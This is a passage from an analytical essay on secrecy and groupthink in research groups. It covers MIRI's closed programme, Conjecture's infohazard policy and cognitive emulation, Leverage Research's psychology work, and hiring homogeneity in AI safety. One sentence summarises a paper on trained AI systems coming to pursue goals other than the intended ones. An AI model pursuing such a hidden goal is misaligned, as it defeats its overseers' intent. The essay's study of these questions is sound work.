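The cause of the failure would be better evidence, but Soares did not know it. He wrote that MIRI might have carried out the work badly, the problem might have been too hard, or the underlying theory might have been flawed. Poor execution would be weak evidence about the choice of direction. That explanation is consistent with MIRI's early complaints about slow software development and with Soares's remaining hope for the theory.

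If the problem was too hard, that would count somewhat against MIRI's research taste, because choosing a problem well includes judging whether anyone can solve it. But MIRI had only called success "very possible", and a project that will probably fail can still be worth trying if success would be valuable enough. In 2026 the leading AI companies still train their systems by gradient descent, so nobody else has found a practical replacement either, though few people have looked for the kind MIRI wanted.

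A flaw in the theory would be the strongest evidence that nondisclosure did harm, because outside theorists might have caught it. MIRI has published nothing that would let anyone check for one.

Soares also wrote that the work was moving too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive. MIRI may therefore have dropped an approach that would have worked with a few more decades. In that case, its decision to stop depended as much on a forecast about the AI industry as on the quality of the research.

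The way the programme ended reflects well on MIRI. Its leaders gave up on their own ideas about two years after announcing them and said so plainly, whereas groups affected by groupthink explain away bad news, and many companies and universities drop failed projects without comment. Still, outsiders cannot tell whether two years was quick, because they don't know when the first signs of trouble appeared.

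After their own approach failed, MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen and expected their next direction to look unlike anything popular elsewhere. This was consistent, since the failure of one approach does not make others more promising. But they had just overrated a direction they knew intimately, which gave them some reason to doubt their judgement of directions they knew less well.

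MIRI's experience of the pandemic seems to count against the idea that seclusion makes a group stubborn. In March 2020 many of its researchers left Berkeley for rural areas to live and work together in quarantine groups. MIRI reported shorter feedback cycles, more experiments on decisive questions and more changes of direction, the biggest of which was abandoning the 2017 programme. However, the programme had already been disappointing a year earlier, and the secrecy policy kept most outsiders away from the work even before the move. The move probably changed how much the researchers talked to each other more than how much criticism they got from outside. The long-lived engineering teams that Katz and Allen studied had lost both kinds of contact, so closer contact among colleagues may have helped MIRI. This is a guess, because the only evidence is MIRI's own impressions and there is no comparison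 group.

### Published work from the same years

MIRI's public research was more useful to others. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) explained how training an AI system for one goal might produce a system that pursues another. Evan Hubinger, then a MIRI intern, wrote it with Garrabrant and three collaborators from outside MIRI. According to MIRI, the paper started new conversations and research across the field. Hubinger later joined the staff on the understanding that his research would stay public by default. In 2020 MIRI researchers also published two mathematical frameworks, one for describing agents and one for reasoning when no available hypothesis is exactly true.

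This doesn't show that open research works better. MIRI chose what to publish and warned that its public work was unrepresentative. Describing a problem is easier than replacing the foundations of machine learning. Garrabrant's scores also suggest that MIRI did not consider its published results of 2018 a great success either. The closed programme may have had successes that outsiders never saw. While working on it, Soares solved the original version of a problem about how an AI system could trust a successor it builds. He promised a paper, which MIRI still listed as forthcoming in its review of 2018.

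### A second closed project

A later MIRI project gives more direct evidence about the effect of closure. From September 2022 to September 2023, Thomas Kwa worked in a small team that Soares mentored. The team first studied the "sharp left turn", Soares's term for the possibility that an AI system's abilities suddenly outgrow whatever had kept it aligned. It later turned to idealised models of goal-directed thinking. Kwa says that they usually dropped a problem after a few days or months because it proved intractable or irrelevant, and that they learned very little in the process.

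Soares met the team for about four hours a day in one week out of every six. He withheld most of his detailed ideas because he thought they might help capabilities research. The ideas he did share could not leave the project without his permission. Since the whole purpose was for the team to absorb his way of thinking, its members had trouble telling which of their own ideas came from his, and this discouraged Kwa from sharing anything.

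Near the end of the project, the team talked to Shlegeris, who had left MIRI. Kwa says Shlegeris pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have quit earlier if he had heard them earlier. The main problem was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for easy discoveries to be left. Critics of closed groups predict that outside feedback will have this effect, although Shlegeris knew MIRI well and a complete outsider might have been less persuasive.

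Kwa also found it hard to disagree with Soares. He says Soares became visibly distressed when he thought someone was mistaken, so the team learned to express less disagreement. Peter Barnett, another member, thought the team had lost months on work that Soares did not consider promising. Barnett guessed that Soares may have held back his own preferences to test the team's research taste. If so, the test wasted time, because nobody told the team that it was going wrong.

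Not everyone on the team shared Kwa's view. Jeremy Gillen agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment, but he found the secrecy rules basically reasonable and said he had learned more in six months than at any other time in his life. Vivek Hebbar was still pursuing a direction he credited to Soares's mentoring. Kwa blamed the project's failure on the team's inexperience as well as Soares's methods. An open project with the same people might have failed too, but it would probably have heard from someone like Shlegeris sooner.

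### What outsiders have learned

In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities, after losing most of its hope that alignment research would succeed in time. It has not published a technical postmortem of the 2017 programme. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* complains that nobody outside MIRI really knows what it tried in some research areas or why those attempts failed. Another group could spend years on the same approach and run into the same obstacle. When MIRI announced its nondisclosure policy, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that it would at least generate data about the consequences of not publishing. MIRI's staff may have learned a lot from those consequences, but they have shared very little of it.

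A reader commenting on MIRI's latest fundraiser (MIRI, 2025) asked for a list of the organisation's projects and their costs. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI didn't publish such lists because it wanted the freedom to try unusual things without justifying each one, and that it preferred donors who accepted this. He said the reason was not fear of helping capabilities research. He described a large research push around 2020 and 2021, possibly the nondisclosed programme, as "absolutely the right bet" even though it had produced essentially nothing. He also said that MIRI's staff seem to be "pretty calibrated" when they estimate a project's chance of success, but he gave none of the forecasts.

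## Conjecture's secrecy policy and cognitive emulation

Conjecture, a for-profit alignment company in London, published its rules on what researchers could tell each other online. MIRI never published its own, and former staff disagree about how strict those rules were. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in early 2022 and raised about $10 million that year, mainly from commercial investors. Leahy and Black had previously helped run EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that built large language models and released them publicly, so inexperience with open research does not explain the company's secrecy.

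### Secret, private and public projects

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) classed projects as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project. A private project was open to certain groups, such as everyone at Conjecture or everyone at another alignment organisation. Staff could discuss a public project with anyone. Each secret or private project had an access document, which listed who knew about it and which facts they had agreed to share more widely.

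The policy covered only information that might speed up the arrival of AGI, but Conjecture interpreted this broadly. Staff were not supposed to reveal that the company was interested in a technique for training AI systems faster, even if someone else had already published it, because doing so might draw attention to the technique.

Secrecy also applied between colleagues, on a need-to-know basis. Employees could tell each other that they worked on something secret, but nothing more. Ideally, people with no need to know would not learn how many secret projects there were. One person, the infohazard coordinator, had access to all of them. Leahy, the chief executive, held this role.

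It was much easier to make a project secret than to make it public. Anyone could ask to start a project in secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. Moving a secret project to private required the agreement of every member and the coordinator. Making a private project public required the agreement of every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky and three other alignment researchers, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, for this role. The outsiders' task was to prevent dangerous releases, not to judge the quality of the research, so a harmless paper with a bad idea in it could pass.

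Conjecture justified the internal secrecy with a calculation. If each of 30 people keeps every secret with probability p, and their lapses are independent, all 30 do so with probability p^30:

| Chance that one person keeps every secret | Chance that all 30 do |
|---|---|
| 99% | 74% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 90% | 4% |

Conjecture concluded that secrets shared with the whole company would leak. Suppose instead that the 30 people work on six secret projects, five to a project. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, each project has a 77% chance of staying secret (0.95^5). The chance of a leak somewhere in the company is the same as when everyone knows everything, but each leak exposes one project instead of all six.

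### Who could compare projects

The same arrangement makes it harder to judge whether the company is working on the right things. If staff talked freely, all 30 could compare any of the 15 pairs of projects in the example, but if each person knows only one project, only the coordinator can compare any of them. Team members can still tell whether one another's experiments were sound, but not whether another team has a better use for the money or has already failed at the same thing.

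Conjecture saw an advantage in this, because whoever ran the company would have an overview of all its work. But nobody else could check how that person interpreted it. The company would depend on one person's research taste for its largest decisions, however many talented people it hired.

The policy also made calibration harder to check. By default, staff were to discuss secret and private projects aloud and avoid writing about them where possible. People who don't write down what they expect a project to achieve are likely to later remember being less optimistic than they were.

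Conjecture knew that secrecy had costs. Its policy lists among its considerations that asking many people about one's work helps a lot, and that nearly all ideas are useful mainly as input to other people's thinking. The policy also discusses loneliness. Most employees were young immigrants who socialised mainly with colleagues, largely by talking about projects, and Conjecture expected stressed or isolated people to leak more. It considered not assigning anyone only to secret projects, but did not promise this. It also preferred not to hire people who had trouble keeping secrets, which is sensible for preventing leaks but may exclude some researchers who think best by arguing with whoever is around.

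The list of people allowed to know about a secret project could include outsiders, and members could propose adding a critic. Staff could also keep learning from other groups. If someone at a social event described an idea close to a secret project, the employee had to say nothing about the project but could find out how far the other person had got. Conjecture therefore planned to be secretive without being insular, like the private subgroup in Wu's simulations, which learned from everyone else's data but didn't share its own.

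### Eight months of mostly public research

*Conjecture: a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) concluded that most of the company's efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment. Secrecy can't explain most of these poor early results, because the main projects were public.

The interpretability team had tried to understand the inner workings of neural networks. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to say what the neuron does. The team proposed studying polytopes, which are regions of a network's internal space, instead of neurons, and found that this reduced the problem. But nobody could yet do anything new with the result, and Conjecture rated its current practical value as negligible. Conjecture also argued that models like GPT are best understood as simulators, which can produce many different characters depending on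 the prompt. This idea was popular, but experienced researchers who already had their own intuitions about such models did not find it helpful. Refine, a training programme with five participants, was supposed to generate radically different research agendas. It didn't, and Conjecture decided not to repeat it.

In its retrospective, Conjecture blamed too much polishing more than too little criticism. It had spent months on single projects, partly to avoid embarrassment and partly to make its research easier for funders to understand. This partly supports Soares's view that explaining unfinished work to outsiders slows a group down, but Conjecture's remedy was the opposite of his. It switched to short experiments, reported learning more in two months than in the previous six, and promised to publish rough work sooner so that outsiders could correct it. The promise excluded information covered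 by the secrecy policy, and three months later that included the company's main research agenda.

### Cognitive emulation

In February 2023 Conjecture announced that it would concentrate on cognitive emulation (CoEm), an attempt to build AI systems whose abilities have predictable limits and whose reasoning people can follow. *What is Conjecture's research agenda?* gives the example of a system that would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". A player should be able to follow such a system's reasoning and see where it might go wrong, whereas a normal chess program may choose an excellent move for reasons no player would recognise.

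Conjecture was trying to bound the system rather than give it good goals. It considered bounded systems an easier target than a fully aligned AGI, and a useful step towards one. It wanted to minimise what it called "magic", the unexplained computation inside large neural networks. But it withheld most of the technical details, arguing that other companies were racing to build the most powerful and general AI systems they could.

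Readers therefore had an aim to discuss but hardly any method. Several asked for a concrete research path, or for even one example experiment. Others asked whether such systems could compete with ordinary ones, or whether the plan relied on governments banning the alternatives. Three readers spent a few hours on the proposal and published a list of questions, including how anyone would predict what an understandable system might later learn to do. They pointed out that fully understanding a two-year-old's brain would not tell us what the same person could do at thirty.

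Readers who offered opinions disagreed about basic points. One argued that cognitive emulation would be harder to build than any other AGI, that AI researchers had tried similar things without success before deep learning, and that somebody else would therefore reach dangerous AI first. Another replied to a similar complaint that researchers should welcome a proposal that was unlike everyone else's and not obviously bad. Readers also disagreed about whether imitating people would make a system safe. People are hard to interpret and often behave badly, but engineers could inspect and edit a program's internal connections, which nobody can do with a brain. Readers did not have enough detail about Conjecture's plan to tell whether any of these arguments applied to it.

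### The 2023 critique and Conjecture's reply

In June 2023 two anonymous critics covered Conjecture in the second instalment of *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*. They argued that all of its public research combined would fall short of a workshop paper, a fairly low standard in machine learning. In their view, Conjecture's posts did not make their assumptions clear or state how confident the researchers were, and their evidence looked cherry-picked. Staff would report an interesting observation without building on it or testing it in other settings. Conjecture had published nothing in peer-reviewed venues and had little contact with machine learning researchers outside AI safety. The critics also wrote that staff often became defensive when criticised privately and missed the main point.

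The critics also objected that only the chief executive, as coordinator, could see everything. Employees might therefore be unable to evaluate the company's strategy, or even to tell whether its work was making AI more dangerous. But the critics did not know how much of the research was secret in practice, so they were criticizing the policy as written.

They noted that Conjecture had not responded to readers' requests for a research path for cognitive emulation and its strategic assumptions. They suggested that if the details were too dangerous to publish, a small group of trusted researchers could evaluate them.

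Conjecture's leaders called the critique a hit piece and declined to answer it point by point. They agreed that their research output had been weak, and noted that they had already said so publicly. They complained that the critics relied on private conversations they could not respond to, attacked strategies the company had abandoned, and did not engage with its current direction. They also said that they had discussed their plans with about 15 grantmakers, in more depth than almost any other AI safety organisation had. They offered to debate anyone in public.

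The critics answered that over 90% of their post came from public information and their own impressions, and that little public information existed about the current direction. Conjecture had reasons for withholding the details, but it could not expect outsiders to judge the new plan fairly without them. The debate offer was serious, since Alfour had already discussed the main disagreements in alignment with Christiano, one of the field's best-known researchers, in December 2022, and Conjecture later published the transcript. However, people can debate general beliefs without examining a secret technical plan.

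Some readers thought the critique was unfair. One argued that Conjecture was making a series of risky attempts in the hope of one big success, so a run of unimpressive results was to be expected. This reader thought Conjecture should instead be judged on how it reacted to failure, and that its move to shorter projects was a sensible reaction. Conjecture had also briefly studied sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting a network's activity into interpretable parts that later became popular in the field, and this work led several independent researchers to change direction. The critics replied that $10 million and a team of about twenty were a lot of resources to put into a promising process.

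### Customers and closure

The two researchers who had written about simulators under the shared name janus left Conjecture in late 2022. Many of the interpretability researchers left after the move to cognitive emulation, including Lee Sharkey, who had led the work on sparse autoencoders. They may simply have wanted to continue their own research, but the people who remained were still more likely to favour the new agenda, so their agreement became weaker evidence that it was right.

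By February 2024 Conjecture was fully committed to cognitive emulation. In *2 Years*, Leahy (2024) wrote that after "many months of dead ends" the company had found something, and that it had never been so certain of having a path forward. In his fuller description of the method, researchers would break a thinking task into simple steps, build a combination of language model and ordinary software that performed each step perfectly, and then assemble the steps into harder tasks. To make the language model reliable, they trained it further, partly on artificial data.

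Each step has to be extremely reliable because small chances of error accumulate, just as small chances of a leak do. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish ten steps without an error about 90% of the time, but a hundred steps only about 37% of the time. Leahy claimed that a cognitive emulation could repeat a task any number of times without fault, but he gave no error rates.

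His account answered some of the questions from the previous year:

| Readers' question | Answer in Leahy's account |
|---|---|
| What is the method? | Simple steps, further training, artificial data and ordinary software |
| What would an experiment look like? | None described |
| Could it compete with ordinary AI systems? | Yes, for businesses that want reliability, though it might write worse poetry |
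| How much of the company is working on it? | "All in" |
| How would anyone predict a system's future abilities? | Not addressed |
| Does the plan need governments to restrict other systems? | Not addressed |

Conjecture was by then working with its first business customers. It sold a programming tool called Tactics, which Conjecture described as the foundation of cognitive emulation and which let users review every step of an automated process. Customers gave the company a source of feedback that MIRI's closed programme had lacked, because they could quickly find out whether a process made mistakes without knowing how it worked. But they were testing whether the tool was reliable on office tasks. Their approval would be little evidence that the method could keep a far more capable system under control, which was the research's original aim.

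In December 2024 Conjecture published a roadmap for what it now called cognitive software. In March 2026 Leahy announced that the Conjecture project was coming to an end. He stepped down as chief executive and became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI.

His confidence in 2024 looks excessive in hindsight, but it was one statement without a probability, written partly for potential customers. The closure doesn't prove that the method failed either, since a company can close because it has run out of money or because its founder thinks politics is more urgent than research. Conjecture had already argued in its reply to the critics that the best way to slow the AI race was to push for a ban on superintelligence.

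### Youth, money and ambition

Inexperience probably explains much of Conjecture's weak early research. Its leaders had little track record in alignment research, and the company grew from eight people in March 2022 to at least 22 by June 2023. The critics compared it with Redwood Research, a nonprofit of similar size and budget that had also hired mostly people with no machine learning research experience. They thought Redwood had produced considerably better work, although they also criticised it for having little contact with the wider field. If they were right, inexperience doesn't fully explain Conjecture's weak research. But this is one comparison by two people, and Redwood differed from Conjecture in many other ways.

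Money also affected the direction of the research. The company first polished its work for charitable funders, then turned to investors and products when those funders gave less than it had hoped. The critics estimated in 2023 that about a third of the staff were working on products, such as a transcription service called Verbalize. By 2024 Leahy was describing cognitive emulation as both the path to safe AI and the kind of AI that businesses wanted to buy. Both claims could be true, but Conjecture's need for sales gave it a strong reason to believe them.

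Secrecy may have contributed to Conjecture's funding problem by giving outsiders less to assess. But if the company did share its plans with 15 grant-makers in August 2022, some of the people who declined to support it knew much more than the public did. Conjecture was only beginning to develop cognitive emulation at the time, so they were judging its earlier plans rather than the agenda it later kept secret.

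The agenda was also very ambitious, since Conjecture had about 20 staff and hoped to replace the whole industry's approach to building general-purpose AI. Most such attempts would fail even if the research were done openly.

Secrecy most clearly affected outside criticism of cognitive emulation. Capable people read the proposal, asked specific questions and got no reply for months. The effect of secrecy on judgement inside the company is much less certain, because no public record shows how many projects were secret or how often colleagues were unable to compare them. The departing interpretability researchers had at least published enough for others to continue their work.

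## Leverage Research and unpublished psychology

Leverage Research, a nonprofit founded in 2011, studied the human mind and kept much of its work private from 2012 to 2019, a period that overlapped with MIRI's closed programme. It was not an AI safety group, and early on it ruled out working on artificial general intelligence as too risky. But like many AI safety groups, it recruited from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and from the rationality community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on how to think clearly.

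In a history of its early years, Leverage Research (2023) describes an attempt to start a cycle of self-improvement, in which researchers would use what they learned about people to get better at understanding people, and so learn faster. The project grew to 45 members and cost its nonprofit organisations $3.8 million before the founder, Geoff Anders, dissolved it in June 2019. A smaller successor with the same name works mainly on the history of science.

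Leverage relied largely on what people reported about their own minds. That gave it a much weaker check on its errors than MIRI, whose code had to pass a type checker, or Conjecture, whose software had to work for customers.

### Connection Theory and charting

Anders developed Connection Theory, his account of human belief and action, in 2008 and set out a revised version in Leverage Research's *Summary of Leverage Introspection Research* (2024). According to the revised version, people update their beliefs to explain what they experience as simply as they can, but only where they are paying attention. In this account, people act on what they believe will happen, and everyone has some basic goals that never change and always believes that those goals will be achieved.

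To apply the theory, researchers charted a person's goals. They asked the person to name something he or she did, then asked what was good about it, and repeated the question until they reached a basic goal. A chart had between 150 and 950 entries and at first took about 40 hours to make. The researchers then used the chart to predict which new information would change the person's beliefs and behaviour, supplied that information, and checked whether the change occurred.

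In 2014 Leverage's researchers added a technique called belief reporting, in which the subject says a sentence aloud while intending to tell the truth. If the words come easily and feel right, the researchers take this as a sign that the subject believes the sentence. They treat hesitation or a shrug as a sign against it. In 2018 some researchers began what Leverage calls intention research. They concluded that they could sense other people's beliefs by touching them or from a distance, which Anders attributes to a constant exchange of rich nonverbal signals.

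### Members as research subjects

Leverage Research looked for people who could persist despite opposition, adapt to large changes in their view of the world, and handle intellectual disagreement well. The last criterion should have given the group internal critics, but the first favours people who are good at discounting outside criticism. Leverage says that these criteria excluded many talented people and that the best candidates often lacked relevant skills and experience.

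Leverage sought out recruits in person. Its staff helped with the Pareto Fellowship, a summer programme run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Leverage hired four of the 18 fellows. Payne, a former employee of Leverage's sister training company, Paradigm, says he went from effective altruism meetups to a party at Leverage's apartment building and then to a Paradigm workshop, and sought a job because he found the techniques so useful. If many people joined this way, Leverage was testing its methods on staff who already thought they worked.

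Much of what outsiders know about daily life at Leverage comes from *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, an anonymous 2021 post by a friend of several members. The writer estimates that half the members lived in the building where they worked. Paid staff were expected to have charting sessions with a trainer who also evaluated their job performance, and members understood that they were subjects in experiments on introspection and group dynamics. By this account, someone who felt a session had achieved nothing would have had to tell a manager, who might also be a neighbour. That could bias reports about the sessions even if everybody tried to be honest.

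A former employee replied that the post did not match their experience. Leverage Research describes a place with few formal hierarchies, where researchers chose their own topics. Teams were fairly independent, so members may have had different experiences.

In October 2021 Zoe Curzi, a researcher at Leverage from 2017 to 2019, published an account of lasting psychological harm. Anders at first called it "basically honest". The organisation now accepts that Curzi had negative experiences but disputes much of the account's substance and implications. Its own inquiry, published in 2022, concluded that members' experiences were generally positive but that three to five of about 45 people had very negative ones.

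### What was secret, and from whom

Leverage began restricting information in April 2012. It feared that someone might misuse its psychological techniques, and it did not know how powerful a cycle of self-improvement might become. It also wanted to protect its subjects' privacy. According to *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, members signed an agreement that prohibited them from publishing almost anything, and one member was sternly reprimanded for starting a personal blog on unrelated topics.

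People at Leverage were supposed to share ideas freely with each other, but the organisation had no official system for reporting research, and much of the work went unrecorded. When staff later wrote a report on an old argument-mapping project, they had to reconstruct it from memories, interviews and more than forty documents. Under those conditions, few people could have checked an old prediction against its outcome, even with full access.

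Leverage also had reasons other than secrecy for publishing so little. Larissa Rowe, who later handled its communications, explained that writing for outsiders took time away from research and became harder as the group built up its own concepts. Soares gave a similar reason for MIRI's policy. In *Research Deprioritizing External Communication*, Kaufman (2022), who knew several of the people who started Leverage, says he thinks they stopped seeing publication as a source of useful feedback after Connection Theory got a poor reception.

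### What would have counted as a failure

Connection Theory makes some bold claims. If people always believe that their basic goals will be achieved, one person who has given up on a basic goal refutes the theory. In practice, researchers had ways to explain such a person:

| Apparent counterexample | Explanation available to the researcher |
|---|---|
| Someone states a belief that the theory rules out | The person endorses the statement without really believing it |
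| Someone can't find a belief that the chart predicts | A mental habit is directing attention away from it |
| Strong evidence fails to change a belief | The person wasn't attending to it, or the belief protects a basic goal |
| Someone gives up on a basic goal | The goal wasn't basic, and a deeper one lies beneath it |
| Two people sense different beliefs in the same person | One of them has a concept stuck in their attention |

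Any of these explanations could be right in a particular case, since people do misreport what they believe. But a researcher who can choose among them after seeing the result can make the theory fit almost any result. Anders writes that the research found no violations of the basic rules. He also tells future researchers to expect apparent counterexamples that turn out, "on brief examination", not to be counterexamples. Analysts made a similar mistake about Iraq when they took the lack of evidence of weapons as a sign that the weapons were well hidden.

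The theory could also be made to fit findings from other people's research. A 2012 online post, *A Critique of Leverage Research's Connection Theory*, argued that the theory conflicted with known biases, such as people's insensitivity to the scale of a problem. In the discussion that followed, Leverage's main researcher on the theory addressed studies in which people offered about as much money to save 2,000 birds as 200,000. He replied that people probably give to be accepted by others, and that saving more birds earns little extra acceptance. This is plausible, but if people had offered a hundred times as much for a hundred times as many birds, he could have explained that by pointing to another goal on Leverage's list, such as universal human flourishing.

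At GCHQ, secrecy did not interfere with this kind of correction, because an attack on a cipher either recovers the message or fails, regardless of what the codebreaker hopes. At Leverage, the researcher and the subject judged together whether a sentence had felt true, and often both knew what the theory predicted. Introspection is also unreliable. Wikipedia's *Introspection illusion* describes experiments suggesting that people partly construct explanations of their own minds, yet trust their own introspection more than other people's.

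Anders acknowledges that investigators could change a subject's belief reports just by changing their own intention. He thinks this effect is fairly easy to spot when the beliefs are conscious, and that the basic rules hold regardless. But the researchers inferred those rules from the same kind of reports, so the charts may partly record what the investigators expected to find.

The claims about sensing beliefs have the same problem. When two readers disagreed, one would look for a concept distorting the other's attention and help remove it, after which their readings became more alike. Their later agreement can't show whether this removed errors or taught the readers to agree.

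Subjective outcomes made false results easy to miss, but a closed group could still have tested its readings well without telling anyone outside. For example, someone doing readings could meet 12 strangers and try to pick each one's chart out of four. Guessing would give three correct answers on average, and eight or more only about 0.3% of the time. Leverage Research describes checking readings by asking the subject, comparing them with the subject's chart and trying interventions, but mentions no blind test like this.

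Changes in behaviour were Leverage's best evidence. Anders recommends looking for large, lasting and abrupt changes. This is sensible because people are less likely to imagine such changes than a shift in feeling, though a subject who knew what was supposed to change might still have tried to bring it about. Anders also claims that people became "substantially smarter" and learned much faster. Ordinary tests with a comparison group could have measured both, but he gives no scores.

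### The claims that outsiders saw

Leverage had outside critics at the start. In January 2012 it put a paper with the evidence for Connection Theory on its website. The head of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had introduced the theory to the rationality community and invited Anders to answer likely objections, according to a reader's comment on *In Defense of Attempting Hard Things*, a 2021 essay by Leverage's former head of operations.

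Yudkowsky recalled asking Anders what the theory predicted that existing psychology did not. In the 2012 discussion, Anders gave an example from his own life. For at least two years, he had spent one to three hours a day reading news sites when he meant to be working. He charted his goals and predicted that he would break the habit if he found another way to learn about the world that did not interfere with his other goals. He tried this in January 2009 and the habit stopped.

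This prediction could have failed, but Anders had made it about himself and wanted it to come true. He accepted that willpower could also explain the result. Other readers replied that any good psychologist would ask what a person gets out of a bad habit. One added that a detailed map of someone's goals may well be useful even if the theory behind it is wrong, so a successful session provides little evidence for the theory.

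In response to the criticism, Leverage's researcher agreed that the existing documents were not persuasive and wrote that neither he nor Anders considered the theory literally true. If early experiments went well, he planned to train people until they reliably produced the same charts and predictions from the same information, then test the theory on a large scale. This was a good plan because two trained people who chart the same person differently can't both be right. The 2024 summary reports no results from such a test.

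Leverage removed the original paper from its website during a 2013 redesign. Kaufman recounts that when another critic argued in 2014 that the paper had counted doubtful predictions as successes, a Leverage employee replied that the paper was obsolete. In 2016 Leverage asked the Internet Archive to exclude its site. Its former head of operations said this was so that people would focus on newer material. Outsiders had made the main objections within two years of Leverage's founding, so its researchers could hear them despite the secrecy. But the secrecy kept anyone from asking later what had become of the testing plan.

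The researchers' confidence seems to have grown in private. In 2012 they had a useful theory that they didn't think was literally true, and in 2024 Anders presented a revised version as rules with no known violations. One would expect this if a closed group became more confident without becoming more accurate, but also if Leverage had found good evidence and not published it. Anders says that some anonymised data is available, but he leaves confirmation to future researchers and argues that nobody should expect old data to settle such new claims.

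Even the later publications differ in the strength of their claims. *The Muscle-Readers, a Historical Sketch*, a Leverage paper from 2023, is about performers who seemed to read minds by feeling small movements in other people's muscles. It leaves open how much information nonverbal cues can carry. A year later, Anders listed among the findings that nonverbal communication is at least as expressive as speech.

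Anders also published four reports on the early research in 2020 and 2021. Kaufman read them and found nothing like the breakthroughs that former staff described. The two men then made a bet. If a Leverage paper based mainly on the research from before 2019 has at least 100 citations by October 2032 from people who never worked there, Kaufman will give $100 to a charity that Anders chooses. Otherwise Anders will give $100 to one that Kaufman chooses. Citations measure influence more than truth, since researchers also cite theories they think are wrong, but the bet leaves the judgment to people outside Leverage.

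One of Kaufman's readers objected that research groups shouldn't have to publish often, because a field needs only one group to make a great discovery, and people who keep explaining themselves drift towards ideas that others already accept. Kaufman replied that he had nothing against unusual research, but that a group that thinks it has succeeded must either act on its results, and so needs to be right, or do the work of explaining them to others, which it has only postponed. The reader agreed that people exploring new ideas need to reason more carefully than people working on established lines.

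### The breakdown of coordination

Leverage also studied how people coordinate, and its own teams' failure to do so was hard to explain away. It thought this work was going well until 2017. In 2018 intention research began to divide the teams, and by early 2019 several researchers had stopped telling Anders or other teams about some of their findings. Anders ended the project that June, partly because the research seemed to be harming some of the people doing it. Leverage Research now says it "certainly failed" at coordination with fewer than fifty people.

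Experts on cooperation can still fall out, and Leverage also blames poor management by inexperienced leaders. But the group had taken years of apparent progress as a sign that it understood the subject, and that sign proved unreliable. Too little argument was probably not the cause, since Leverage lists excessive tolerance of conflict among its mistakes, which hardly fits Janis's picture of groupthink. It also lists disdain for conventional wisdom.

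It is hard to say how much secrecy contributed to any of this, because several other conditions that could have contributed were present at the same time. *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* reports that many members considered Anders one of the best theorists in the world, and a group that believed this of its founder might have trusted his theory even if it had published everything. Members who shared a home, an employer and a circle of friends had a lot to lose by deciding the work was mistaken. The money came from a few technology entrepreneurs who believed in the mission, the team or Anders, so Leverage never had to convince a sceptical specialist. The detailed accounts also date from after the collapse, when former members had reason to reinterpret what had happened.

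Psychology is also hard to do well when researchers publish their work. Many published findings have failed to replicate, and Kaufman thinks the original researchers wrongly believed they were getting good feedback. Other psychologists could at least repeat those studies because the methods and results were public. Kaufman says poor feedback also made him pessimistic about AI safety work around 2015, although most alignment researchers don't use their colleagues' minds as evidence.

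Since 2019 Leverage has published its research by default and released some of its psychological techniques for others to test. In 2021 it capped annual donations at $10,000 from individuals and $50,000 from organisations, partly so that it would not grow faster than the public's understanding of its work. It made an exception for the Thiel Foundation, which was giving $135,000 a year.

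## Hiring and funding among people who share a worldview

MIRI, Conjecture and Leverage Research all kept work secret. Most AI safety researchers post theirs online, but the people who recruit, fund and advise them tend to share the view that AI may soon become powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival. People who doubt this seldom join, so the field may still be short of critics.

### How organisations grow alike

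In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed the attraction-selection-attrition model to explain how an organisation's staff become alike. People apply to organisations that seem to suit them, organisations choose the applicants who fit in, and people who turn out not to fit leave. Each step makes the staff more similar, even if nobody intends it. *Do People Make the Place?* (Bretz, Ash and Dreher, 1988) describes Schneider's warning that an organisation full of similar people gets worse at responding to outside changes, and that it stagnates and eventually fails unless it counteracts the trend.

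Researchers have had trouble observing the individual steps of the attraction-selection-attrition model. Bretz and colleagues gave students personality tests, showed them taped interviews with two imaginary employers, and asked which job offer they would accept. One employer rewarded individual achievement and the other joint effort. Students who chose different employers differed on only one of 14 traits, the need for achievement. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* looked at who stayed in an organisation and found no support for the model.

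The predicted outcome has more support. Schneider, Smith and colleagues, in *Personality and organizations*, found that personality differed between 142 American organisations in a study of about 13,000 of their managers. Satterwhite, Fleenor and colleagues, in *A case for homogeneity of personality at the occupational level*, found similarity within occupations too, so the process might shape a whole field. But organisations can differ on average while the people inside each one vary widely. *Testing the homogeneity hypothesis of personality* (2021) examined 2,745 managers at 165 European organisations, and its measures of agreement within an organisation were only 10–39%.

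All these studies measured personality. An AI safety organisation can select for a belief, which is much easier to spot in an application, so its staff could have very different personalities and still share the same premises.

Schneider himself came to recommend hiring for fit, arguing in *People Management in Work Organizations* (2020) that successful organisations attract and keep people who suit the job, the company's ways of working and its goals. This may be good advice for a company with the right goals, but it is riskier for a research group still trying to find out what it should work on.

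### Recruits, referrals and grants

People often first become interested in AI safety online. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes how the community's ideas spread through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. *Now what?*, a post for would-be recruiters, repeats an old joke about effective altruism's "pyramid scheme", in which anyone who brings in "two other people like me" has doubled their impact. The post warns that if everybody did this, nobody would do the research.

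Transformer reported in late 2025 that applications to the MATS training programme had risen about twentyfold in three years, and that getting in was nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. Mentors with that many applicants can choose people who are very able and already share their worldview. Referrals from friends narrow the field further. Researchers who want to join the Alignment Forum, an online discussion site, must first earn "significant trust" from existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough. MIRI was stricter still and required a close fit on research taste.

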